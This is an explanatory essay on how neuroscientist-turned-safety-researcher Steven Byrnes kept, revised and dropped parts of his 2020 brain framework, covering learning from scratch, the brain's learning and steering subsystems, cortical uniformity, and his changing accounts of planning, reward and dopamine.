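# What Steven Byrnes kept, revised and dropped from his 2020 framework for the brain

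## The 2020 post and Byrnes's review of it

In September 2020 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had turned to AI safety research, published *My computational framework for the brain* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The essay sets out seven principles for how the brain computes. Its central idea is that the brain has two parts, a neocortex that starts out knowing nothing useful and a set of innate circuits beneath it that steer what it learns to do. In the winter of 2021–22 Byrnes reviewed his own essay and listed seven ways his views had changed.

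Byrnes has kept the two-part picture of the brain, but he has renamed both parts, moved the border between them, and disowned much of what he wrote about planning and reward. The last change is fundamental because in 2020 reward was his main explanation of how one part of the brain steers the other.

Byrnes came to neuroscience to learn in advance how to make brain-like AGI safe. This is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses learning and thinking algorithms similar to the brain's, and he thinks researchers may one day build it. A learning algorithm copied from the cortex would not come with human aims. On his account, innate circuits drive people towards food, friends and other goals. He called the question of how they do so "The Most Important And Time-Sensitive Problem In All Of Neuroscience", and he wanted researchers to reverse-engineer these steering circuits before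 they worked out the cortex's learning algorithm.

Outside the forum, Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his later version of the theory a "remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". The writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for the cortex, and so was already inclined to agree with Byrnes.

### The parts and the terms

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and in humans nearly all of it is neocortex. The striatum, a cluster of cells deep inside each hemisphere, helps select actions and learn from their results. The cerebellum sits at the back, under the cortex, and is best known for making movements smooth and well timed. The telencephalon is the cortex together with the striatum, the hippocampus (which matters for memory) and the amygdala (which matters for fear and other emotions).

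The hypothalamus and the brainstem lie lower down. The hypothalamus is a small region that regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, and the brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. The top of the brainstem contains the superior colliculus, a visual system separate from the visual areas of the cortex.

Four terms from machine learning recur throughout. Byrnes uses *generative model* to mean a learned pattern that predicts inputs, outputs or the activity of other such patterns. His example is a model for an image of "85", which predicts an "8" next to a "5"; the model for "8" predicts certain contours. *Reward* is the signal, computed by innate circuits, that measures how well things are going and trains the learner. A *value function* is a learned estimate of future reward, like a chess player's sense that a position is winning many moves before the game ends. In *supervised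 learning*, the learner finds out afterward what its output should have been, as a weather forecaster does the next morning. Reward provides less information, because a low reward shows that something went wrong but not what the learner should have done.

### The seven principles

Byrnes built the essay on these claims:

1. The brain consists of two subsystems: the neocortex with its helpers (the hippocampus and parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum), which is the home of beliefs, goals, planning and conscious awareness, and the "subcortex", which is everything else.
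2. All parts of the neocortex run, to a first approximation, the same learning algorithm, although its settings and its initial wiring differ from region to region.
3. The neocortex starts as a "blank slate", like a machine-learning model with random weights, and can do nothing useful until it has learned from inputs, outputs and rewards.
4. The neocortex searches among many generative models, which it can snap together ("purple" and "jar" make "purple jar"), and it favours those that predict correctly and those that predict more reward, while treating its own actions as one more thing to predict.
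5. The subcortex steers the neocortex towards biologically useful behaviour, mainly by sending it rewards at the right moments.
6. Steering is hard because the subcortex has no concept of a debt or a bet, so it has to rely on its own crude sensory processing and on whatever it can pick up from the neocortex's outputs.
7. Science knows much less about the algorithms of the subcortex than about those of the neocortex.

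The claims depend on one another. A learner that starts with nothing and runs one general algorithm has no reason to look for food or company, so something else must supply the reason. That source must be innate, so it cannot interpret what the learner has learned. Someone who rejects the blank-slate claim has much less reason to pose the steering problem. Doubts about cortical uniformity weaken the case less, because a cortex that used several algorithms could still start out empty.

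Byrnes did not try to prove any of this. He wrote that he was painting a picture, that the neuroscience literature contained nearly all of his claims along with their opposites, and that he "can't be bothered to put in actual references". He proposed judging the picture by whether its pieces were plausible and together explained everything known about human psychology and neuroscience. He thought they did: "I believe it! Try me!" That standard is demanding, but an author can easily feel he has met it, because a loose enough picture will fit many facts.

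Byrnes claimed little originality. He took the emphasis on a divide between cortex and subcortex from the "triune brain", an old theory of brain evolution that he thought mostly wrong. He shared the idea that outputs are a kind of prediction with predictive coding, a school that treats the brain as a prediction machine. The exception was the steering question, which he had not seen anyone in the literature treat as a problem that needed solving.

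### How LessWrong reviewed the posts of 2020

Each year LessWrong's users review old posts to see which have lasted. The review of 2020 posts had a preliminary vote, a discussion phase for written reviews, and a final vote. In *2020 review the discussion phase*, the organisers invited authors to say what they had hoped a post would accomplish, what was hard or easy about writing it, and what they would have done differently. Byrnes mainly answered the last question.

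*Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that users nominated 400 posts, of which 121 received the at least one review needed to reach the final ballot. 211 users then cast 2,877 votes. Byrnes's own review appears to have been enough to qualify his post. microCOVID, a calculator of infection risk, ranked first among all voters, and Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines ranked first among the site's higher-rated users. *2020 Review Article*, a January 2022 overview of posts that had drawn enough votes, covers the framework and two companion posts in a single sentence. Voters were judging whether a post made a significant intellectual contribution, so even a high rank would have been weak evidence that the post's neuroscience was right.

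Other people's reviews would have been more useful on that point, but there seem to have been none. Byrnes's is the only review of this post among the leading entries in *Reviews 2020*, a list on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum. A member of the LessWrong team did review a neighbouring post, Alex Zhu's investigation of cortical uniformity. The list of errors in the framework is therefore Byrnes's alone. It covers what he had come to doubt, and a working neuroscientist might have picked out different errors.

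Byrnes probably wrote his review in December 2021 and edited it some time in 2022. A list of links on LessWrong gives 15 December 2021 for what appears to be this comment, which fits the discussion phase. But the comment in its present form refers readers to his "intro series", and in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series halfway point* Byrnes writes that weekly posting began in January, which was January 2022. The note at the top of the essay that points to the review is also dated 2022.

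### What he changed

Byrnes reviews the essay in a relaxed tone. He says he wrote it early in his self-study of neuroscience and that, on rereading it, he is "only slightly embarrassed to have my name associated with it", which was better than he had expected. He calls the seven items "shifts", though in his 2022 note at the top of the essay he refers more bluntly to "updates and corrections and retractions".

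| Claim or term of 2020 | Verdict in the review | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "Blank slate" | He now says "learning-from-scratch" | Renamed |
| Neocortex and subcortex | Now a "learning subsystem" (the whole telencephalon and the cerebellum) and a "steering subsystem" (including the hypothalamus and brainstem) | Renamed, with the border redrawn |
| Cortical uniformity | Still correct, at least in a weak sense, but much less central than learning from scratch | Given less weight |
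| Planning by probabilistic inference | He "would probably drop" it; something like it is part of the story, but the brain mostly works differently | Dropped, with a remnant kept |
| Reward, wherever the word appears | "safe to assume I described it wrong in at least some respect" | Called wrong without details |
| The diagram of neocortex and subcortex | Misleading "for various reasons" | Called misleading, with the details left to notes beside it |
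| "Analysis by synthesis" | He doubts that he used the term correctly and should have written "probabilistic inference" | Renamed |

Two of these rows are mainly about wording. In 2020 Byrnes suspected that "blank slate" might provoke people, and he offered "memory system" as a milder alternative. He kept the underlying claim, that the neocortex is useless until it has learned something, under the new name. He also decided that the term "analysis by synthesis" belongs to research on sound.

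He also describes the change from neocortex and subcortex as "new terminology", which understates it. In 2020 he started from the neocortex as the seat of intelligence and added the structures that help it. In the review he sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch. The new rule can move a structure from one group to the other, and the theory now depends on whether each structure learns from scratch, which experiments could in principle settle separately for each one.

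On uniformity, he retreats to the weaker claim that someone who completely understood one part of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding any other part. He has kept this change of emphasis. In the latest revision (January 2026) of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post in the later series, he still calls the learning-from-scratch hypothesis central to how he thinks the brain works.

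Byrnes wants to drop the phrase "probabilistic inference" in one row and add it in another, but the two rows concern different functions of the neocortex. "Analysis by synthesis" was his name for how the neocortex works out what is going on, by searching for the generative models that best predict its inputs, and he is content with "probabilistic inference" as a description of that. He mostly gives up "planning by probabilistic inference", his account of how the neocortex chooses what to do, in which it treats an action as another variable to predict and the prediction brings the action about.

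Byrnes's verdict on reward covers more of the essay than any other in his review, but it is the least specific. The word appears about ten times in the essay, under four of the seven principles. Reward is an input that the neocortex tries to predict, a standard by which it picks among generative models, and the main tool the subcortex uses to steer. Byrnes does not say which of these uses he got wrong or how badly. "At least some respect" could mean loose wording in one place and a mechanism that doesn't work in another. The vagueness affects the part of the essay he thought most important and most original, the steering problem, because his 2020 solution to it relied largely on reward.

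The specifics are in the series. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes compared brain-like AGI to a kind of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that uses a model of the world and a value function with many dimensions. The 2020 essay has no value function by that name, but its generative models predict reward along with everything else.

The review doesn't discuss the post's claims about how generative models combine, the separate sensory systems of the subcortex, or how little anyone knows about subcortical algorithms. These omissions don't necessarily mean Byrnes still held those claims, since he offered only "some shifts" in a short comment on a long essay.

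### Corrections outside the review

Byrnes also corrected the essay itself, in notes that are mostly undated. Some point to newer posts, and others withdraw claims that the review never mentions. In 2020 he had suggested that the subcortex could infer a grim outlook from a neocortex that never predicts or imagines reward, and had promised a post on depression along those lines. His note reads "that was wrong". He had also proposed that the subcortex rewards the neocortex for cringing before pain, and so teaches it to reveal when it is thinking of pain. He now calls this "probably not quite the right mechanism". In a third note, he moves the amygdala from the subcortex to the neocortex's side. Some of these notes are older than the current version of the review, because he says there that he had already flagged some of the shifts in the essay.

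In 2024 he added a note at the end, saying that he had switched a couple of links to better discussions but that other parts and links "are still bad". He referred readers to the same review for the details. His judgement in the note is harsher, but he added no new corrections. He was harsher still about a companion piece, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a 2020 post about an experiment on salt-deprived rats. In a 2024 notice at the top, he labelled that post "deprecated", a label the framework essay does not have. He wrote that the post has "some kernels of truth" and directed readers to a replacement.

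All this editing makes it awkward to quote the essay as a record of what Byrnes thought in 2020. The Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio, published the opening of the essay without the notes, and its wording matches the current page through the first two principles. The later principles can't be checked this way. In a later addition near the end, marked "Edited to add", Byrnes raises the possibility that nobody will find a way to keep brain-like AGI under human control, in which case people could argue against reverse-engineering the neocortex at all.

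Under the third principle, Byrnes writes that the neocortex "and the rest of the telencephalon and cerebellum" start out blank. The telencephalon includes the amygdala, but under the seventh principle the original text lists the amygdala with the subcortex, which Byrnes insisted was not a blank slate. Either the 2020 essay contradicted itself or Byrnes later broadened the sentence under the third principle without marking the change.

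## Which parts of the brain learn from scratch

### What the new name rules out

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* explains the term that replaced "blank slate". A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the organism no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. Byrnes gives the examples of an artificial neural network with random weights, which produces garbage until training improves it, and an empty flash drive, which is no use for looking things up until someone saves something on it.

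"Blank slate" made learning from scratch sound emptier than Byrnes meant. Genes can give a system that learns from scratch its rules for changing connections and producing outputs, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. These can be complex. Byrnes would say the cortex learns from scratch even if it ran 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. He excludes only content that is useful before any learning, such as a cortical circuit that recognises a snake the first time one appears.

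Learning from scratch is also compatible with innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. A learning circuit could work out how to sing it by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with much the same song. Most people would rightly call that song innate, even though the circuit that produces it learned it from scratch.

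Not every change in the brain counts as learning from scratch. Mice have a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes them more aggressive the more fights they win. Byrnes compares this kind of circuit to a counter in a computer program, because it may have only one adjustable quantity and would not work better if it were bigger. He accepts that there is a grey area in principle, but says every real example he has looked at falls clearly on one side. The superior colliculus may be harder to classify than he allows. It keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and can realign them in an animal wearing prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes perhaps eight adjustable numbers, but says he doesn't know the details.

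### Where the boundary runs

Byrnes has redrawn the line between the two parts of the brain several times.

| Version | Parts on the learning side |
|---|---|
| Essay, September 2020 | Neocortex and hippocampus, with parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum |
| Undated note in the essay | The amygdala joins them |
| Byrnes's review, winter 2021–22 | The whole telencephalon and the cerebellum |
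| Series, first version, early 2022 | The whole telencephalon, the cerebellum and the thalamus: 96% of the brain by volume |
| Series, since July 2024 | Cortex, striatum and cerebellum, broadly defined: more than 90% |

The July 2024 change came from embryology. The neuroanatomist Larry Swanson divides the telencephalon into three layers, the cortex, striatum and pallidum. Byrnes decided that parts of the pallidum are basically an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, and that calling the whole telencephalon a learner had been "a bit too broad". Other parts of the pallidum could be included or excluded, depending on what one counts as the inputs and outputs of a learning algorithm. He also stopped including the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex. He still thinks one of its main jobs is to help run the cortex's algorithm, but it has other jobs too.

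Byrnes corrected an earlier boundary in his review, and has since corrected it again in the changelog of the series. The review still lists the whole telencephalon as learning from scratch.

In the current version, the cortex includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and the striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation, and the rest of the amygdala's learning parts. Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of brain volume and the cerebellum about 10%, so a small rounding error could put the total below the claimed "more than 90%". *Two subsystems* (2022), the next post in the series, assigns the rest of the brain to the Steering Subsystem.

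Byrnes expects minor exceptions, perhaps some small nucleus that runs a useful behaviour without having learned it. Allowing for exceptions is reasonable, but if every structure found to have innate skills could be reclassified as one that doesn't learn from scratch, the theory could never fail. It can be proved wrong because Byrnes commits himself on the big structures. He could reclassify the pallidum with little damage to the theory, but the theory would not survive reclassifying the cortex.

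### Why cortical uniformity became less important

In his 2020 principles, Byrnes listed cortical uniformity, the idea that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, ahead of the blank slate. He no longer relies on it, because a cortex that ran thousands of algorithms would need as much steering as a cortex that ran one.

Byrnes can still use the cortex's uniformity to argue that it learns from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If all of it runs nearly the same algorithm, learning would explain why its regions end up with such different skills, since engineers can train one kind of network to produce text, images or robot movements by changing the data. Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex full of innate skills would work. Ohmae and Ohmae (2024) start from the same puzzle in both the neocortex and the cerebellum, and they also look to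 general-purpose AI circuits for an answer. They treat a circuit's structure, its inputs and outputs, and its learning algorithm as separate elements, so two regions can share a structure and still do different work.

The argument depends on how uniform the cortex is. Byrnes points out that the six-layered cortex shades gradually into the older three-layered kind. He argues that two unrelated algorithms could not blend like that, because nothing useful lies halfway between them, but one algorithm with different settings could. However, *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, a study of gene activity in single cells, found a sharp change in neuron subtypes between the primary and secondary visual areas as early as week 20 of pregnancy, so those two areas differ before any visual experience.

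Byrnes can count such differences as settings, so they don't contradict the weak version of uniformity that he kept in his review. But "settings" could cover so many differences that it is hard to say what finding would refute the weak version. Few people defend a stronger version. When a commenter remarked that only Jeff Hawkins, the neuroscience writer and entrepreneur, believed in literal uniformity, Byrnes replied with a quotation in which Hawkins also denied it.

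### Byrnes's other evidence

Newborns offer the most direct test. If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, other parts of the brain must produce any useful behavior a baby hasn't learned. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that evidence increasingly pointed to subcortical control of newborns' perception and movement. In October 2024 he added a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They think the literature on child development often credits the cortex with what the brainstem does.

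Byrnes is wary of this evidence. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies do it. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. It is also hard to tell which part of a baby's brain produces a given behaviour. An idle cortex at birth fits Byrnes's hypothesis, but it is equally consistent with innate circuits that mature later, as teeth do. Newborn behaviour therefore can't do much to prove learning from scratch, though it could refute it if someone traced an unlearned skill to the cortex.

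Byrnes's most technical argument concerns *pattern separation*, in which a brain circuit mixes its inputs in many random combinations before passing them on. He explains it with a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at new sites. An engineer could feed unemployment figures, grocery prices and restaurant ratings straight into a network, or could first combine them at random in thousands of ways and let the network learn which combinations are informative. In the second approach, only the connections after the random layer learn. That may suit the brain, because neurons can easily correct errors in one layer of connections but may struggle to do so through several.

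Tiny neurons called granule cells seem to do this mixing. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. The hippocampus has them too, as do many areas of the neocortex in layer 4, which receives much of the incoming signal. Byrnes thinks granule cells connect to nearby inputs at random. A genome of less than a gigabyte is hardly big enough to list the connections of 50 billion cells, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells. If the mixing is random, the genome can't specify what any one granule cell will signal, so whatever receives the signals has to learn what they mean.

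This argument would be strong wherever its premise holds, because evolution could not set the later connections in advance. Byrnes also relied on it in 2020, when his main reason for the blank slate was how the neocortical algorithm works, including its random re-encoding. But the evidence for randomness is strongest for flies and the cerebellum, and he says he isn't sure about vertebrates.

His main reason has changed. For years he has assumed learning from scratch while trying to explain facts about psychology and the brain. He argues that a false assumption would soon have led to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations he likes. This deserves some weight, because success under a restrictive assumption is better evidence than success under a permissive one. But the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because he can attribute behaviour that seems innate to the brainstem or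 to learning in the womb.

A 2023 paper in *Nature*, cited in Asterisk, adds some indirect support. It found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. This doesn't show that the cortex has no such instructions.

### Innate modules and evolutionary pretraining

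Byrnes finds it hard to say how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. A veteran of the field told him that the question sounded like "nature versus nurture", a debate everyone had tired of in the 1990s. He published a fuller survey of opinion in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He names as one likely ally Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), O'Reilly requires any account of cortical learning to come close to a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. That fits Byrnes's picture, although a general-purpose algorithm could also start from useful initial connections.

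Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker take the opposite view, that natural selection equips the mind with specialised systems for problems our ancestors met again and again, such as choosing mates or spotting cheats. They argue that a general learner would face too many possible lessons in too little time, and that animals that already had the answers would outcompete it. Byrnes is enthusiastic about their subject but thinks they have the wrong framework. He agrees that people have many specialised instincts, but disputes that these are in the cortex.

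Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining". Engineers often train a network on a large body of data, then adapt it to a new task with a little more training. In this analogy, evolution is the first round of training and an animal's lifetime is the second. Tony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) makes the related argument that animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured wiring, which the genome stores in compressed form because it is too small to list every connection. Byrnes also starts from the genome's limited size, but infers that local connections are random. The genome's size doesn't settle which view is right, because a short rule can produce a great deal of order.

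Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single thing, without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. He also points out that in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a learning centre, the mushroom body, and to a separate region, the lateral horn. A 2010 study of the worm *C. elegans* likewise reported one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses. He argues that if these circuits were pretrained, we would expect a single pathway that starts with genetic settings and then improves. The separate innate pathway supports his view, but he admits that he doesn't know how much the worm's learning pathway has to learn.

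### Jan's objections

The most detailed challenge came from a reader, Jan, in the comments on Byrnes's post. Jan asked why evolution wouldn't have given the cortex some initial idea of an edge, since this would be useful and edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes. Byrnes answered that random pattern separation would make this impossible. Jan did not dispute this for the cerebellum and the fruit fly, but gave three reasons to doubt it for the cortex.

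Sensory areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, so neighbouring cells in layer 4 carry similar signals. Mixing those signals at random loses little information, and evolution could still wire the next layer to a particular place on the map. The wiring from layer 4 to the layers above it also isn't random, at least in maturing animals. It targets particular parts of the receiving cells, and neighbouring connections tend to be active together. When experimenters sewed animals' eyelids shut before the animals had seen anything, cells in the visual cortex still responded selectively to lines at particular angles.

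The point about maps is the strongest objection to the pattern-separation argument. Randomness among a few dozen neighbouring cells is compatible with order on a larger scale, so "impossible" was too strong. It is less clear how evolution could use that order. A circuit wired to one place on a visual map could respond to something at the upper left, but it would still have to learn to distinguish a hawk from a leaf.

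Byrnes asked whether the cells in the eyelid experiments would still prefer certain angles without *retinal waves*. These are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. He suspects that the waves serve as fake sensory data for the cortex to learn from in the womb. Jan replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less coordinated have abnormal visual responses and fail to track moving stripes.

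Jan's answer supports Byrnes's claim, because it suggests that the visual cortex needs activity to organise itself and doesn't simply unfold from a genetic plan. It also makes the claim less striking, because if genes produce the waves and the cortex learns about edges from them, then evolution has partly determined what the cortex contains at birth. Byrnes can call this learning from scratch, just as he does with the birdsong, but it is close to what others call pretraining. The remaining difference is how much the cortex could learn this way. Sweeping waves could plausibly convey edges, motion and which points on the retina are neighbours, but it is hard to see how they could convey a face.

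Jan also asked when a brain counts as "initialised". Neurons migrate, connect, fire and lose connections all at once, with no moment at which building stops and learning starts. To get round this problem, Byrnes suggested imagining a program that did everything useful the neocortex does, for the same reasons, and asking whether it would look like a learning-from-scratch program. Jan accepted that such a program could well end up in much the same state as a brain, but was not convinced that real brains keep all their innate information out of their initial connections. The similarity may be enough for someone who wants to know how brain-like AGI might work, but learning from scratch as a claim about biology also requires that the initial connections contain no innate information.

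### Organised activity before experience

Newer studies show organisation in the human cortex well before birth. idw's *Neue Studie aus Kiel* (2026), a German press release, describes a study of brain scans from 871 people, including fetuses from the 21st week of pregnancy. Fetuses can't be shown moving dots on a screen, so the researchers measured how closely spontaneous activity in the primary visual area matched activity in the two areas next to it, and compared the result with adult maps. Those neighbouring areas already had the basic adult layout for distance from the centre of gaze and for direction. Fetuses open their eyes only at about week 28, so sight can't be the cause. The researchers suspect retinal waves. They averaged their results over hundreds of children because the signal from a single fetus is too faint.

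*Functional organization of the human visual system at birth* (2025), a preprint based on scans of 584 newborns, reports three visual pathways with adult-like layouts within hours of birth. The dorsal pathway, which in adults largely handles location and movement, was close to its adult form at the earliest ages tested, but the ventral pathway, which largely handles recognition, was still immature.

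These results rule out a literal "blank slate", but they are compatible with learning from scratch, because a map of the visual field counts as wiring. It determines where signals go and doesn't by itself enable a baby to do anything. The immature ventral pathway even fits Byrnes's view, since he would expect recognition to involve the most learning.

Organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, allow a stricter test because they have no eyes. Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues found that neurons in human and mouse organoids fire in structured sequences, some rigid and some flexible, much as they do in slices of cortex from newborn mice. Cultures of separated neurons lacked this pattern, though *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex* reports that such cultures do develop synchronised bursts. The sequences therefore seem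 to depend on how the tissue is built. *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* reports that organoids with different mixtures of cells form differently organised networks without outside input.

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), describes these sequences as instructions "for understanding the world". The experiment can't show that, because activity can't be useful or useless to an organoid, which has no body or surroundings. Byrnes had already discussed a similar idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, that the brain starts with a stock of meaningless patterns and experience attaches meanings to some of them. Byrnes did not object to it, and compared it to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis in machine learning, which says that a large random network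 contains, by luck, smaller networks that suit the task, and that training brings them out.

Experience clearly matters later on. *Early visual experience refines the retinotopic organization* (2023) studied people who had regained their sight after cataract surgery, and concluded that early vision refines a map that is presumably innate. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* found that activity in the primary visual area follows other sensory and motor areas more closely in sighted adults, but the prefrontal cortex more closely in blind adults. The same area of cortex can evidently end up coupled to different parts of the brain. *Sensory-driven neural circuit maturation and implications for neurodevelopmental disorders* (Wang, Huilgol and colleagues, 2026) describes brain development as guided by neural activity, which is at first spontaneous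 and later driven by the senses. Both Byrnes and someone who believes in pretraining could accept that description as it stands.

None of these studies tested whether the cortex can guide a useful action that it has never had a chance to learn. Even a positive result might weaken Byrnes's hypothesis less than one would expect. A commenter on another of his posts, *The short-term predictor*, sketched a circuit that mostly learns but has a few connections set by genes, so it could make an animal flinch from the start. Byrnes doubted that any part of the brain works this way. If one did, he wrote, learning from scratch would be wrong, "but not in a really significant way". Even if the cortex had a handful of innate reflexes, people would still have to learn most of what they know, and the steering problem would remain.

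## Planning and reward

In 2020, Byrnes thought one process produced both beliefs and actions. He now thinks the brain learns what is true and what is worth doing in different ways, and most of his corrections on planning and reward follow from that change.

### One process for beliefs and actions

In the 2020 essay, each generative model makes predictions with a degree of confidence attached. Byrnes calls these predictions *feedback* signals. A *feedforward* signal indicates that an input or a model really is active. The models compete, and the neocortex discards those whose predictions conflict with the inputs or with better-established models and favours those that predict more reward.

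Some predictions concern output lines, such as those that move muscles. These predictions also act as commands, so a model that gives a 98% chance that an output line will be active makes it active. Suppose a hungry woman is sitting on a sofa. A model in which she walks to the kitchen and eats predicts more reward than one in which she stays put, so her brain selects it. That model includes predictions about her legs, so she gets up. Byrnes called this "planning by probabilistic inference".

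The same process should also make people believe whatever would be pleasant. Byrnes accepted this, since people do think wishfully, but the theory seems to predict far too much of it. In a 2019 post that the essay draws on, he imagined someone receiving an unmarked gift box. Under the theory, a hungry person would expect food in it, and a person in a noisy room would expect earplugs.

His solution was to make reward a tiebreaker. He argued that evidence and prior beliefs usually settle what an observer should think, so reward has little influence. But evidence can't decide between predictions about one's own actions, such as "I will stand up" and "I will stay seated", because either can make itself true, so reward decides. This works well for actions but less well for the sealed box, because there is little evidence about its contents.

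Byrnes added a note to the 2019 post, apparently in June 2021, saying that reward works through very different mechanisms in different parts of the brain and that evidence can more or less override it. This revision removes most of the excess wishful thinking that the original account predicted, but it also gives up the idea of a single process.

This fits the review, where Byrnes mostly gives up planning by probabilistic inference but guesses that something like it is "part of the story". He doesn't say which part he would keep. It may be the idea that a plan is a pattern in the cortex that represents a person's own actions together with their expected results.

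Byrnes's correction to "analysis by synthesis" changes only the name, not his account of perception. He suggests the equivalent term for sight might be "vision as inverse graphics", which means working back from an image to the objects that would produce it.

### Temporal-difference learning in the comments

Byrnes began to revise his account of reward in the comments under the essay. A reader asked how the brain decides which of its models to credit for a good result. Byrnes replied that he had been saying that models "make predictions about reward just like they make predictions about everything else", but that this might not be exactly right. He suggested *temporal-difference learning* (TD learning), in which a learner revises its estimate of future reward when results are better or worse than expected.

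In his sketch, each generative model in the frontal lobe has a number of "reward-prediction points". The brain predicts reward by adding up the points of all the active models. Every active model then gains points if the reward is higher than predicted and loses points if it is lower.

Suppose three active models have 2, 3 and 1 points, so together they predict a reward of 6. The actual reward is 9, so the error is 3. At a learning rate of 0.1, each model gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. The models now have 2.3, 3.3 and 1.3 points, and the next time all three are active they predict 6.9. If the reward is 9 again, the error is only 2.1 and the prediction rises to 7.53. A model that was active by coincidence gains as much as the others, but it will lose points at other times when it is active and no reward follows.

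In the essay, reward is one of the things a model predicts, but in the comment it is a score attached to the model, so an accurate model can still have a low score. Byrnes thought the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) kept track of this score.

Byrnes also saw an advantage for planning. A chess player carrying out a six-move plan has one model of the whole sequence, and that model is still active when the plan succeeds. The brain can then credit the model at once, instead of passing credit back through the moves one by one.

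The sketch leaves out what makes TD learning distinctive. The usual formula is:

error = (reward just now + value now) − previous value

The "value now" term lets a learner improve before any reward arrives. If the three models predicted 6, no reward came, and the next moment's thoughts predicted 9, the error would be 0 + 9 − 6 = 3. Read literally, Byrnes's sketch would give an error of −6, because it compares the prediction only with the reward. He introduced the sketch with "If I understand it right", and later changed his mind about TD learning twice.

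### Dopamine and the 2021 version

Much of the evidence for TD learning in the brain comes from Wolfram Schultz's experiments on monkeys, which Byrnes reviewed in June 2021 in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. Unexpected juice caused a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst came at the light instead of at the juice. If the juice did not arrive, dopamine fell below its normal level at the moment the juice was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this as the pattern of errors that TD learning would produce.

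Byrnes listed findings that fit TD learning less well. During training, the dopamine burst at the light grows faster than the burst at the juice fades, whereas TD learning predicts that they should change at the same rate. Animals depleted of dopamine stop looking for food but still swallow food placed in their mouths, so dopamine seems to affect motivation as well as learning. He concluded that the system imitates TD learning but that "no part of it is actually literally doing TD learning". He instead proposed a circuit that predicts the reward due in the next second or so, and a dopamine signal that carries the difference between that prediction and the result.

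He soon abandoned this. In a later comment he called it "a very strange proposal" and wrote that he couldn't remember why he had believed it. He also said practically everything in the post about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. In the 2022 series he returned to a form of TD learning.

Byrnes kept other ideas from the post for longer. He described a loop in which the cortex proposes thoughts, the striatum estimates their value, and further circuits amplify the better ones. For example, someone walking past an alley might remember the new ice cream shop down it. Dopamine then makes that thought more likely to occur to them the next time they pass, and more likely to get their attention when it does.

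He also argued that the brain uses several kinds of training signal, like a teacher who can give an overall grade, grade a single page, or write in the correct answer. Songbirds provide good evidence that the brain grades some activities separately. In one midbrain region, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons connect to the bird's song-control system, and those are the neurons that signal errors in its singing.

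### How the brain keeps or drops a thought

The replacement in the series is a form of *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*. The actor chooses what to do, the critic estimates how well things will go, and the model predicts what will happen. Byrnes assigns the actor and the model mainly to the cortex and the critic to the striatum. His term for how good or bad a thought seems, all things considered, is *valence*. A decision goes roughly like this:

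1. The cortex settles on a thought, such as going to the gym. Perception and knowledge limit the options: nobody can see a cat on an empty desk by wanting to.
2. A bank of learned predictors, the Thought Assessors, judges the thought. One of them, the critic in the striatum, estimates its valence, and others estimate what it implies for particular bodily reactions.
3. The Steering Subsystem sets the actual valence, either by accepting the striatum's estimate or by overriding it.
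4. If the valence is high, the thought persists, leads to further thoughts and can move muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. The striatum adjusts its estimate towards the actual valence, and the cortex learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

Evidence first limits what a person can believe, which deals with the gift box example. Valence then selects among the thoughts that remain. Byrnes still expects some motivated reasoning, because people can choose which thoughts to pursue.

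In Byrnes's 2020 framework, many models competed at once. He still thinks some options compete in parallel, but now adds that people compare whole thoughts one after another, such as going to the gym, then the café, then perhaps the gym again. Each thought involves almost the entire cortex, so two of them can't be fully active together. He supports this mostly with introspection, but also cites recordings from rats that appear to imagine one route and then the other at a fork in a maze.

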